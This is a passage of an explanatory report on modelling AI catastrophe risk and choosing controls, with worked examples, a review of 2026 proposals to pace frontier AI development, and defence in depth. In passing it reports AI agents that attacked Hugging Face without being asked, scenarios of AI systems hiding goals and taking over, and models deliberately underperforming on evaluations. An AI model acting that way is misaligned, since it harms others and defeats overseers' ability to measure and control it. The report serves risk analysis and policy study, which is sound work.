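The AI of late 2025 helped mostly with privilege escalation, which left lateral movement the harder of the two. A defender who had planned around attacks from earlier years would have ranked them in the wrong order. A more capable AI would help with more of the attack, including lateral movement.

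The bottleneck score and the Shapley value measure different things, but a simple equation connects them:

$$\log \frac{U_t}{B_t} = (-\log B_t) - (-\log U_t)$$

The left side is the tactic's contribution to the uplift. The right side is how far AI has reduced the tactic's difficulty, measured before normalizing the scores to add up to 1. A bottleneck is a stage that is still difficult, while a driver of uplift is one that has become much less difficult.

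In an invented attack with two steps, attackers succeed at the first step 10% of the time without AI and 11% with it, and at the second 50% of the time without AI and 90% with it. AI therefore raises the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 9.9%. The second step accounts for 86% of the uplift, but the first remains by far the bigger bottleneck. The first step's bottleneck score rises from 77% to 95%, although attackers have become slightly better at it, because the scores are relative and a step can become a bigger bottleneck just because the others have become easier.

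The equation also limits how much each step can contribute to uplift. If attackers already succeed at a step 85% of the time, even perfect AI assistance at that step can multiply the overall chance of success by only 1.18. Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts to estimate uplift for steps with a baseline success rate of 85% or higher, which saved time without much effect on the result.

The better of the two control points depends on who is acting. An AI developer can stop its model from helping attackers but can't make their task harder than it was before AI. In the example, if the model refused to help with the second step, the chance of a successful attack would fall from 9.9% to 5.5%. Refusing to help with the first step would lower it only to 9%. The developer should therefore concentrate on the second step, the driver of uplift.

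A firm defending its own network has more options. If a security product cut attackers' success at the first step by one percentage point, their overall chance would fall by 0.9 points, compared with 0.11 points for the same cut at the second. By Birnbaum importance, the first step, the bottleneck, is the better target. But it already stops 89% of attackers, and improving it further may be difficult. Halving attackers' success at either step would halve their overall chance. Neither score measures leverage by itself, because cost matters too, and a defender who could halve the 90% more cheaply than the 11% should work on the second step.

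Bottlenecks can also be identified by the resources they take, rather than by probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares SaferAI's approach with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources the whole attack requires. A step that always works but takes three months of skilled labour would be a bottleneck by that definition and would score zero on SaferAI's. If AI reduced the three months to a day, the probability of success would stay the same, and SaferAI's model would have to include the effect elsewhere, as more attackers or more attempts.

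SaferAI's models also probably oversimplify how controls interact. They treat every tactic in an attack as necessary, so blocking any one would stop the attack, and the effects of controls on different tactics multiply. Within a tactic, however, attackers may have alternatives. If they can get into a network either by phishing or through a flaw in its public website, better email filters will help less than you would expect from the phishing figures alone. The models also don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although SaferAI acknowledges that more criminals would probably try an attack that had become easier. A control that made success less likely might therefore also reduce the number of attempts, and the models would then understate its value.

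## Testing whether the ranking can be trusted

Nobody can check a map of AI catastrophes against past cases, the way an insurer checks a flood model against decades of flood records, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which might stand in for them, have left few good records. Analysts would need outcomes to show that the map is accurate, but they build it to prevent those outcomes. The 22 experts at their workshop didn't resolve this problem, but they proposed some partial checks.

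One test is *backtesting*, which means running a model on past years and comparing its figures with what happened. This is possible in principle for ordinary cyber attacks, which leave records, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about the damage and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers build AI into their routine work, it also becomes harder to observe how well they would do without it.

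Even a successful backtest might be weak evidence for the ranking. In the worked example of the AI company, competitive pressure makes both weak testing and weak safeguards more likely. Suppose a second team accepts everything on that map except the arrow from pressure to testing. It sets the probability of weak testing at 30%, the average on the original map, regardless of pressure.

| | Original map | Map without the arrow |
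|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 9.68% | 9.76% |
| Fall from removing pressure | 5.72 points | 1.88 points |
| Fall from removing weak testing | 5.68 points | 5.76 points |
| Fall from removing weak safeguards | 3.68 points | 3.76 points |

The two maps have almost the same total risk, but pressure ranks first on one and last on the other. Telling the totals apart reliably would take records from about half a million companies. A better check would be to test the disputed arrow between pressure and weak testing directly. On the original map, 50% of companies under high pressure have weak testing and 10% of those under low pressure do, while on the other map the figure is 30% for both groups. A survey of about a hundred companies could probably show which pattern is closer to reality, although something else might still explain a correlation between pressure and weak testing.

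Jackson and colleagues call this kind of check *partial model validation*. Their example is the uplift study, in which researchers give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model, set them a challenge and measure how much the model helps them. They suggest running these studies as randomised trials and comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model, because an estimate that already includes a trial's result will automatically agree with it. Such a trial can test one or two of the map's tables, but it can't show how many novices would attempt a real attack, so a map can pass the check and still rank the controls wrongly.

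### Checking that the figures fit together

Some errors can be found without any data. Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Interaction Network Model*, last edited in December 2025, attributes about 70% of current AI risk to interactions between risks. It ranks racing between AI developers as the most important "hub", and estimates that targeting such hubs is 40–80% more efficient than addressing risks independently. If those figures were sound, the foundation with 20 million dollars would have a strong reason to put most of its money into easing competition.

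Language models wrote the wiki's pages. The wiki's creator calls it early and experimental, and warns that a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's model. The page's to-do list includes completing the quantitative analysis, with eight placeholders to fill. The 70% figure has no calculation beside it, but it appears again in a table as quantitative evidence for rating the likelihood of harm as high.

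The probabilities on the page also conflict with one another. In one scenario, racing leads to AI systems that develop their own goals during training. The systems hide those goals and become locked into infrastructure, and democracy breaks down. The page gives the five steps individual probabilities of 80%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and a combined probability of 0.4% if they are independent, but the product is 0.036%. The page also gives each later step a higher probability conditional on the one before, and these figures do multiply to the 3.8% it lists. The interactions between steps would therefore make the scenario more than 100 times as likely, not 9.5 times as listed.

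The individual and conditional figures can't both be right either. If racing has a probability of 80%, and systems develop their own goals half the time when it happens, then

$$\Pr(\text{own goals}) \ge 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

but the page lists 30%. In another scenario, the final probabilities multiply to 3.6%, about half the listed 7.1%.

Racing may still be a good target. But Longterm Wiki labels the cost-effectiveness of its leading interventions "high" or "very high" without giving costs, so a reader can't recalculate the ranking or the claimed gain in efficiency. The foundation would have to make its own estimate. A map that passed these checks would be worth testing further, though it could still be wrong.

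### Varying the numbers

The next step is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst varies the inputs within plausible ranges and sees how much the results change. According to Jackson and colleagues, conclusions from sparse data can change significantly when inputs vary within such ranges. An error in an input matters less if varying that input widely barely changes the total risk.

An analyst choosing controls should watch their ranking as well as the total expected harm. Doubling the death toll in every scenario doubles the expected harm but doesn't change the order of the controls. A much smaller change to one probability can reverse the order of two nearly tied controls.

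In the worked example, suppose the analyst is unsure of two inputs. The probability that a capable attacker exists might be 5%, 10% or 20%, and the probability that the system is misaligned might be 10%, 20% or 40%. These values give nine combinations. The table shows how much removing each factor reduces the total risk, and how often each factor ranks near the top.

| Factor removed | Smallest fall | Largest fall | Ranks first | Ranks first or second |
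|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 2.9 points | 10.9 points | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Weak testing | 2.7 points | 11.7 points | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Weak safeguards | 1.7 points | 7.7 points | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The ranges overlap too much to help much with the choice, but the counts are more useful. Pressure never ranks last, whatever the values of the two inputs, because it can't fall behind both weak testing and weak safeguards at once. It falls behind weak testing only if misalignment is more than twice as likely as a capable attacker, and behind weak safeguards only if misalignment is less likely than a capable attacker.

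Real maps have many more uncertain inputs, so analysts usually have a computer draw thousands of combinations of values at random and count the rankings in the same way. The counts depend on which combinations the analyst allows. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that writes malware well is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But modelling every correlation soon becomes impractical, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45.

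Correlations can also change the counts. If more capable AI made attackers and misalignment more likely in equal proportion, only three of the nine combinations would remain: both low, both middling and both high. Pressure would rank first in all three, but never by more than 0.16 percentage points. Reporting only that it "ranked first every time" would hide how small its lead was.

Workshop participants also discussed checking whether Shapley values rank the inputs in the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues regard a stable order as a sign that the model is internally coherent, but stress that it doesn't guarantee the model represents real risks accurately.

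### Varying the arrows

Changing the numbers on the original map nine times gave no hint that pressure could rank last. Removing the arrow from pressure to testing puts it last in eight of the nine combinations:

| Factor removed | Ranks first or second with the arrow | Ranks first or second without it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Weak testing | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Weak safeguards | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

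Here one doubtful arrow affects where pressure ranks more than large errors in two of the probabilities do. A sensitivity analysis that changes only the numbers can therefore make a ranking look much more reliable than it is.

Analysts find it hard to question arrows they drew themselves, so separate teams should each draw the map, ideally from the same evidence and without seeing each other's work. Each team then puts in its own numbers, varies them and ranks the control points. Two teams may well agree on most of the arrows but choose quite different probabilities, and the comparison should show whether differences in the ranking come from the arrows or the probabilities.

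To make the comparison, the teams have to use the same definition of the harm and match up their factors, since one team's "competitive pressure" may include rivalry between states and another's may not. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models with different structures, such as a fault tree and a Bayesian network, is a challenge in itself.

The foundation should also keep the results for each map separate. If it adds up the columns above, weak testing ranks first or second in 14 of 18 cases, safeguards in 12 and pressure in 10. This favours testing if the two maps are about equally plausible. But the totals don't show that nearly all the doubt about pressure comes from one arrow, which the foundation would need to know before paying for more research.

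### When several models agree

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for the yearly damage from cyber attacks and still agree that intervention A is better than B and B is better than C. Jackson and colleagues regard agreement on the order as a positive sign. Disagreement between models can reveal which assumptions matter most.

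The ranking of interventions should be more reliable than the estimated sizes of their effects, because many errors affect every intervention alike. If a team overestimates the number of attackers by a factor of ten, its estimate of the damage will be ten times too high, but the best way to make each attack less likely to succeed may be the same.

Errors in the arrows, however, can leave the size of the risk nearly right and the order wrong. Imagine that three teams all omit the arrow from pressure to testing. They also disagree about the probabilities of a capable attacker and a misaligned system:

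| | Attacker | Misaligned system | Total risk | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 5% | 20% | 7.9% | Testing, safeguards, pressure |
| Second team | 10% | 20% | 9.8% | Testing, safeguards, pressure |
| Third team | 10% | 40% | 15.5% | Testing, safeguards, pressure |

The three teams' totals differ by a factor of two but their rankings are identical, which is the pattern Jackson and colleagues describe. If the omitted arrow exists, however, all three rankings are wrong about pressure. Restoring the arrow and keeping the same numbers moves pressure from last to first for the second team and from last to second for the other two, and safeguards drop to last for all three.

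How much agreement should count depends on how independent the models are. Suppose each of three models has a 70% chance of ranking two interventions correctly, and that either intervention is equally likely to be the better one. If the models' errors are independent and all three favour A, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

Now suppose there is an even chance that the models share the assumption that settles the question, so that they're all right or all wrong together. Their agreement then gives

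$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7^3}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} \approx 76\%$$

This is only slightly better than trusting one model.

AI risk models can easily share assumptions because their builders read the same papers and use the same benchmarks. Some builders also now replace human experts with language models, whose answers depend heavily on their training data, so estimates from ten language models could amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions. Jackson and colleagues also consider this practice circular, because AI systems would be helping to estimate the risk from similar systems.

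One recommendation is to run an ensemble of models with different assumptions, with weather forecasting as a precedent. Forecasters use *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to models that are more likely to predict well, and this has produced well-calibrated forecasts. But weather models can be tested every day. For catastrophes that have never happened, the weights have to come mostly from judgement, so averaging would reflect the modellers' opinions of their own models.

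An ensemble is still useful if the teams deliberately disagree about the assumptions that matter. One team could assume that competition hardly affects testing, and another that it affects everything. A control point that ranks near the top on both maps has passed a harder test than one that ranks first on ten similar maps.

The workshop discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a template for a body that combines independently built models. Jackson and colleagues observe that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. If they put the same pressure on every team, agreement between the teams would be even weaker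 evidence.

### Choosing what to learn next

An arrow that can change the whole ranking looks like an obvious subject for research. But like the regulator's test for dangerous models, such research helps only if the result can change the choice. The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to learn something before choosing. If $F(a, \theta)$ is the fall in risk from option $a$ when the unknown fact is $\theta$, then

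$$\text{value of information} = E_\theta\left[\max_a F(a, \theta)\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[F(a, \theta)\right]$$

The first term is the average result if the foundation learns the fact and then picks the best option. The second is the best average result it can get without learning the fact.

Suppose the foundation can remove one factor, at the same cost for each, and gives the arrow from pressure to testing an even chance of existing. Without more research, it should remove weak testing, which would lower risk by an average of 5.72 percentage points. If it first learned that the arrow exists, it would remove pressure instead, lowering risk by 5.72 points rather than 5.68. If it learned that the arrow doesn't exist, it would still remove weak testing. Although pressure ranks first if the arrow exists and last if it doesn't, removing weak testing is a good choice in both cases, so learning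 which is true would add only 0.02 points to the average reduction in risk.

Now suppose the arrow definitely exists, but the chance of a capable attacker is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Without more research, the foundation should remove pressure, for an average fall of 6.15 points. If it learned that the chance was 5%, it would choose testing instead, for a fall of 5.84 points. If it learned that the chance was 20%, it would still remove pressure, for a fall of 7.44 points. The average of these two falls is 6.64 points, so learning the chance is worth 0.49 points, about 25 times as much as learning whether the arrow exists. These figures assume perfect answers and no delay. A real study would be worth less, and the foundation would have to subtract its cost.

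Events will eventually settle some questions. Forecasters can arrange these in a *conditional tree*, which branches on whether some earlier event happens and gives the probability of the final harm on each branch. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe by 2040 is 10%. One possible event next year has a 50% chance of happening, and the risk would be 11% if it did and 9% if it didn't. Another has only a 10% chance, but the risk would be 40% if it happened and about 6.7% if it didn't. Finding out whether the first event happens would change the estimate by one percentage point, compared with an average of six points for the second, so the less likely event is more informative.

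If the foundation would fund better testing at both 6.7% and 40%, though, the second question might lead it to spend more in total but wouldn't help it choose between controls. To choose what to watch for, forecasters would need to estimate how much each control would reduce the risk on every branch.

### False precision and missing considerations

Critics often accuse numerical risk models of false precision. Workshop participants raised a similar concern, doubting that complex models are worth building when the data are sparse and biased. A detailed model can seem accurate even though its results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. A simpler model may be more stable and easier to understand.

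The modellers reply that a risk model is meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to quantify the uncertainty openly, and participants suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. They also argue that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers on it, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

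This is a fair answer as long as the ranking reflects the uncertainty in the numbers behind it. In the worked example, pressure beats weak testing by 0.04 percentage points. Reporting them as first and second would be false precision, even if every estimate came with a range, and it would be more honest to call them tied.

A harder problem is that the map may omit a *crucial consideration*, one that would overturn the conclusion if the analyst took it into account. Wider ranges don't guard against this, because they cover only uncertainty about things already on the map. An explicit map makes it easier for an outsider to notice what is missing, but only if the outsider thinks about the problem differently from the people who drew it.

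The analyst can still estimate how large an omission would have to be to change the ranking. On the map without the disputed arrow, removing weak testing reduces the risk far more than removing pressure does. Suppose that map also omits a war that could happen only under high pressure, independently of the other catastrophes. The war would have to add about 3.6 percentage points to the total risk before pressure became the better target. That is more than a third of all the risk on the map, and the foundation can judge whether a danger that large could plausibly have been missed. If two controls are nearly tied, almost any omission could change their order.

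A ranking can also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, rather than a fixed schedule alone. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption would each be a reason to rerun the tests.

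## Choosing an intervention by cost, authority and likely reactions

A control point can rank first and still be a poor investment, because the people choosing may have no way to change it. They need to estimate how much of the change they could achieve, how likely they are to achieve it and what the attempt would cost:

$$\text{expected leverage} = \frac{\text{effect of the full change} \times \text{achievable share} \times \text{chance of achieving it}}{\text{cost}}$$

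In the worked example of the AI company, removing competitive pressure lowers the total risk by 5.72 percentage points, while removing weak safeguards lowers it by 3.68. Suppose the foundation could spend half of its 20 million dollars on reducing either one. It could pay for meetings and legal advice to help AI companies agree on a slower pace, which would make high pressure a fifth less likely. But it has no authority over the companies, so it gives the talks a 5% chance of success. It could instead pay specialists to attack the company's safeguards and find weaknesses. The company has promised to fix whatever they find, so the foundation sees an 80% chance of making weak safeguards a tenth less likely.

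| | Easing pressure | Strengthening safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from removing the factor | 5.72 points | 3.68 points |
| Achievable share | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of achieving it | 5% | 80% |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected fall per million dollars | 0.006 points | 0.029 points |

The weaker control point is the better investment by a factor of five. The talks would be better only if their chance of success were above about 26%. A government that could order every company to slow down might have much better odds than that, so it could reasonably choose the upstream factor while the foundation works on safeguards.

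The chance in the formula should count only the difference the money makes. If the company would have hired the specialists anyway, the grant achieves almost nothing, however well they do their work. Delay can also weaken an intervention, and a measure that takes five years to negotiate may have lost most of its effect by the time the parties sign it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Closing borders can stop a pandemic early on, when little is known about the disease, but achieves much less once the disease has spread.

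### Upstream, at the developer and downstream

Upstream measures address why people build dangerous systems and how fast they build them. Developer-level measures include testing, safeguards and security. Downstream measures, such as DNA screening, outbreak detection and backup power, either make it harder to turn a dangerous capability into harm or limit the damage.

A measure at the developer level can have a very wide reach. Kolt and colleagues describe how a minor defect in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and a repair can spread the same way. There are only a few leading developers, so a regulator can deal with each of them. But a safeguard protects only its own model, and anyone it stops can try a different one.

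Efforts against abusive sexual images show how interventions at different points address different parts of a problem. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from AI developers to remove nude images from the training data of some models, from payment companies to limit services to businesses that profit from abusive images, and from Microsoft to test removing from its search results copies of images that victims had reported. Cleaning a dataset helps with every model trained on it, but it can't stop somebody sharing a real photograph. Removing search results works for both real and artificial images, but only after someone has made them. The companies have the authority to remove images, but they rely on organisations that work with victims to tell them which ones to remove.

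Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide defences by the stage at which they stop a catastrophe. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is then a product:

$$\Pr(\text{extinction}) = \Pr(\text{start}) \times \Pr(\text{global} \mid \text{start}) \times \Pr(\text{everyone dies} \mid \text{global})$$

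Upstream and developer-level measures mostly affect the first factor, and downstream measures can affect all three.

They conclude that it's usually best to invest significantly in all three layers, partly because each has diminishing returns. Suppose halving any factor costs $1 million the first time, $2 million the second and $4 million the third. Spending $7 million on prevention alone buys three halvings, which leaves an eighth of the risk. Spreading the same money across the layers buys five, which leaves a thirty-second. The advice is weaker if one layer is much more expensive to improve than the others. For example, response and resilience might be almost impossible to strengthen against a superintelligence that plans around them. The advice also changes if a foundation wants to prevent millions of deaths rather than extinction, because the third factor no longer applies and refuges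 for the last survivors wouldn't help.

### How people react

The expected leverage formula treats everyone else as standing still, but attackers, companies and rivals all respond to a control.

Attackers can switch to another route. In the fault tree for an engineered pandemic, perfect safeguards on the public model would reduce the risk from 9.4% to 3.4%, as long as the chance of theft stays at 10%. If some of the groups that would have bypassed the safeguards try to steal the weights instead, raising the chance of theft to 15%, the risk falls only to 5.0%. To include this substitution, the analyst adds the alternative routes, including other companies' models, and an arrow from the control to the attackers' choice of route. If attempts against the safeguards fall, attackers may have given up or moved elsewhere, so the fall alone does not show that the control worked. A rise in thefts or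 in misuse of other models at the same time is the sign of substitution.

People may also relax other precautions because they feel safer. In the worked example, suppose outside evaluators halve the chance of weak testing, which should reduce the total risk from 9.68% to 6.84%. The company's managers then decide that somebody else is looking after safety and cut the staff who work on safeguards against misuse, making weak safeguards 50% more common. The risk rises to 8.76%, which cancels two-thirds of the benefit. The map therefore needs an arrow from the new control to effort on the other controls. Changes in the company's budgets and staff numbers, or shorter periods between testing and release, should reveal the problem long before any catastrophe.

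A control on careful developers can also give the lead to less careful ones. In an invented race, the first company to build a very powerful system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 12% chance if it is careless. The careful company has a 75% chance of coming first, so the total risk is 6%. It considers a delay that would reduce its own risk to 3% but also cut its chance of coming first to 60%:

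$$0.6 \times 3\% + 0.4 \times 12\% = 6.6\%$$

The delay reduces the careful company's own risk but raises the total risk. It would lower the total only if the company kept more than a two-thirds chance of coming first. If both companies delayed and each reduced its own risk by a quarter, the total would fall to 4.5%.

The analyst represents this displacement by giving each group of developers its own risk and adding an arrow from the rules on one group to the other group's chance of leading. Useful observations include how many months separate the companies' results on the same tests, which company reaches each new capability first, and where researchers, customers and computing power go after the rules take effect.

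### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier development

All three reactions matter for the most prominent recent attempt to act on a shared cause. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, warned that capabilities might come to outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. They asked for the option to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it.

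The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's reasoning and found evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up progress. Anthropic measured what appeared to be a faster trend among its recent models, while the research group Epoch AI found no recent acceleration in independent tests as of August. The institute proposes deciding in advance which automated research activities would be too dangerous. If a company crosses the threshold, it would move staff and computing power away from those activities, and could put them into safety, society's resilience or wider use of existing models. The institute's criteria for any measure include having some benefit even if the danger proves small, and not systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

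In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow the growth of capabilities itself. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He had thought a pause premature in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

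He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators make it possible to check whether a rival is keeping its promises, though they don't reduce competition. Without such checks, each company has reason to suspect the others and speed up.

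#### Replies and legal obstacles

The other leading companies responded quickly. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk supported the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases could reduce misuse, but it would leave companies free to use the same models to build more powerful ones. A day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

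Governments were much less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. That reading has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

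Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four versions of an agreement to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. It also identified competition law as a major obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' scrutiny. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the formula for leverage, changing the law would raise the chance of achieving an agreement but not the strength of the agreement.

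#### What has happened since September

Some of the promised oversight now exists. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

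AI companies kept releasing new models after the endorsements in September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), and OpenAI also released new models. The companies reply that they planned to moderate the pace, not stop. Still, the releases make the endorsements weak evidence that competitive pressure has fallen.

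In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and outlined a law that would bind everyone. It would require companies to assess risks before training a model, submit to outside tests, admit evaluators, and have adequate safeguards before advancing beyond set levels of capability. The law would also limit how soon a new model could help build its successor. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

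Such a waiting period weakens the reinforcing loop between AI and AI research. If a company produces a new generation every 120 days and the whole wait is added to that time, a 14-day wait reduces its pace by about 10% and a 75-day wait by about 38%. If automation had cut the cycle to two weeks, the 14-day wait would halve the pace. A short wait therefore slows development only a little if rapid self-improvement never happens, and slows it most if it does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds the same advantage in a stricter rule that would let companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier.

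OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a different plan. They would set a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and let companies move up a level only after showing that they have safeguards for it. They suggested measuring the level by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. UA.News notes that the plan leaves out the government's role and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

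Companies could try to game any such measure. The AI Futures Project's researchers say a company might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research, though they expect auditors could detect this. If the law instead reserved most computing power for customers, a company might stockpile training data beforehand. Under the researchers' preferred scheme, independent assessors would limit each company's total risk, so a company could advance faster when it had shown that doing so was safe. In their illustrative figures, this would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. They concede that the scheme depends on subjective judgements, which could be swayed by pressure from companies or abused by a hostile government. A cap on computing power is cruder but easier to check.

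#### Objections to pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules to protect it from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't defined the threshold, so it's too early to know how the rules would affect smaller developers.

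Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company earns its money from the chips that new models need, rejects the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan relies on officials whom nobody has aligned with the public interest. Others think the plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be built safely.

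Fear of losing to China is perhaps the most common objection to a national slowdown. Its strength depends on an arrow that many critics leave out of the causal map, from American progress to Chinese progress. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped. *America First*, a post on the newsletter mtslive, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could set the pace alone. If these estimates are right, a national slowdown displaces less development than the invented race suggests, although the one-year figure is a rough judgement and China would eventually catch up.

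Displacement between American companies is a more immediate danger for Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google's autumn releases all came before the announcement, so they don't show that the delay gave it the lead. A change in the gap between the companies on the same tests during 2027 would be better evidence. Anthropic has kept smaller research projects running, which will make up for part of the lost time. There is no sign so far that it has relaxed its other precautions. Amodei reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them, but outsiders would need staffing figures to confirm this.

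Authority now lies mainly with legislators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any bill it passes.

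A foundation can fund work that would make a law easier to enforce, even though it can't pass the law itself. The Institute for Progress recommends that philanthropists fund prize competitions for technology that verifies how companies and countries use their AI hardware. Using the figures in the first example, a $1 million prize would be as cost-effective as the safeguards grant if it raised the chance of an agreement by about 2.6 percentage points.

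## Combining controls that can fail together

A foundation or an AI company will usually pay for several controls, because any single one sometimes fails. *Defence in depth* means arranging them so that the harm happens only if they all fail. Nuclear plant operators, for example, try to prevent faults, watch for the ones that occur anyway, and prepare for an emergency in case both efforts fail. In the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, each control is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

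Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast defence in depth with the older hope of finding one technique that would solve the alignment problem. They doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it as a way to prevent misuse.

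Combining controls reduces risk less when they tend to fail together. If three controls each fail with probability 0.1, independently of one another, all three fail with probability 0.001. For ten such controls, the probability is one in ten billion. But as Dung and Mai point out, if the ten always fail together, the probability stays at 0.1 and nine of them add nothing. Most real sets of controls fall between these extremes.

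### The beta-factor model

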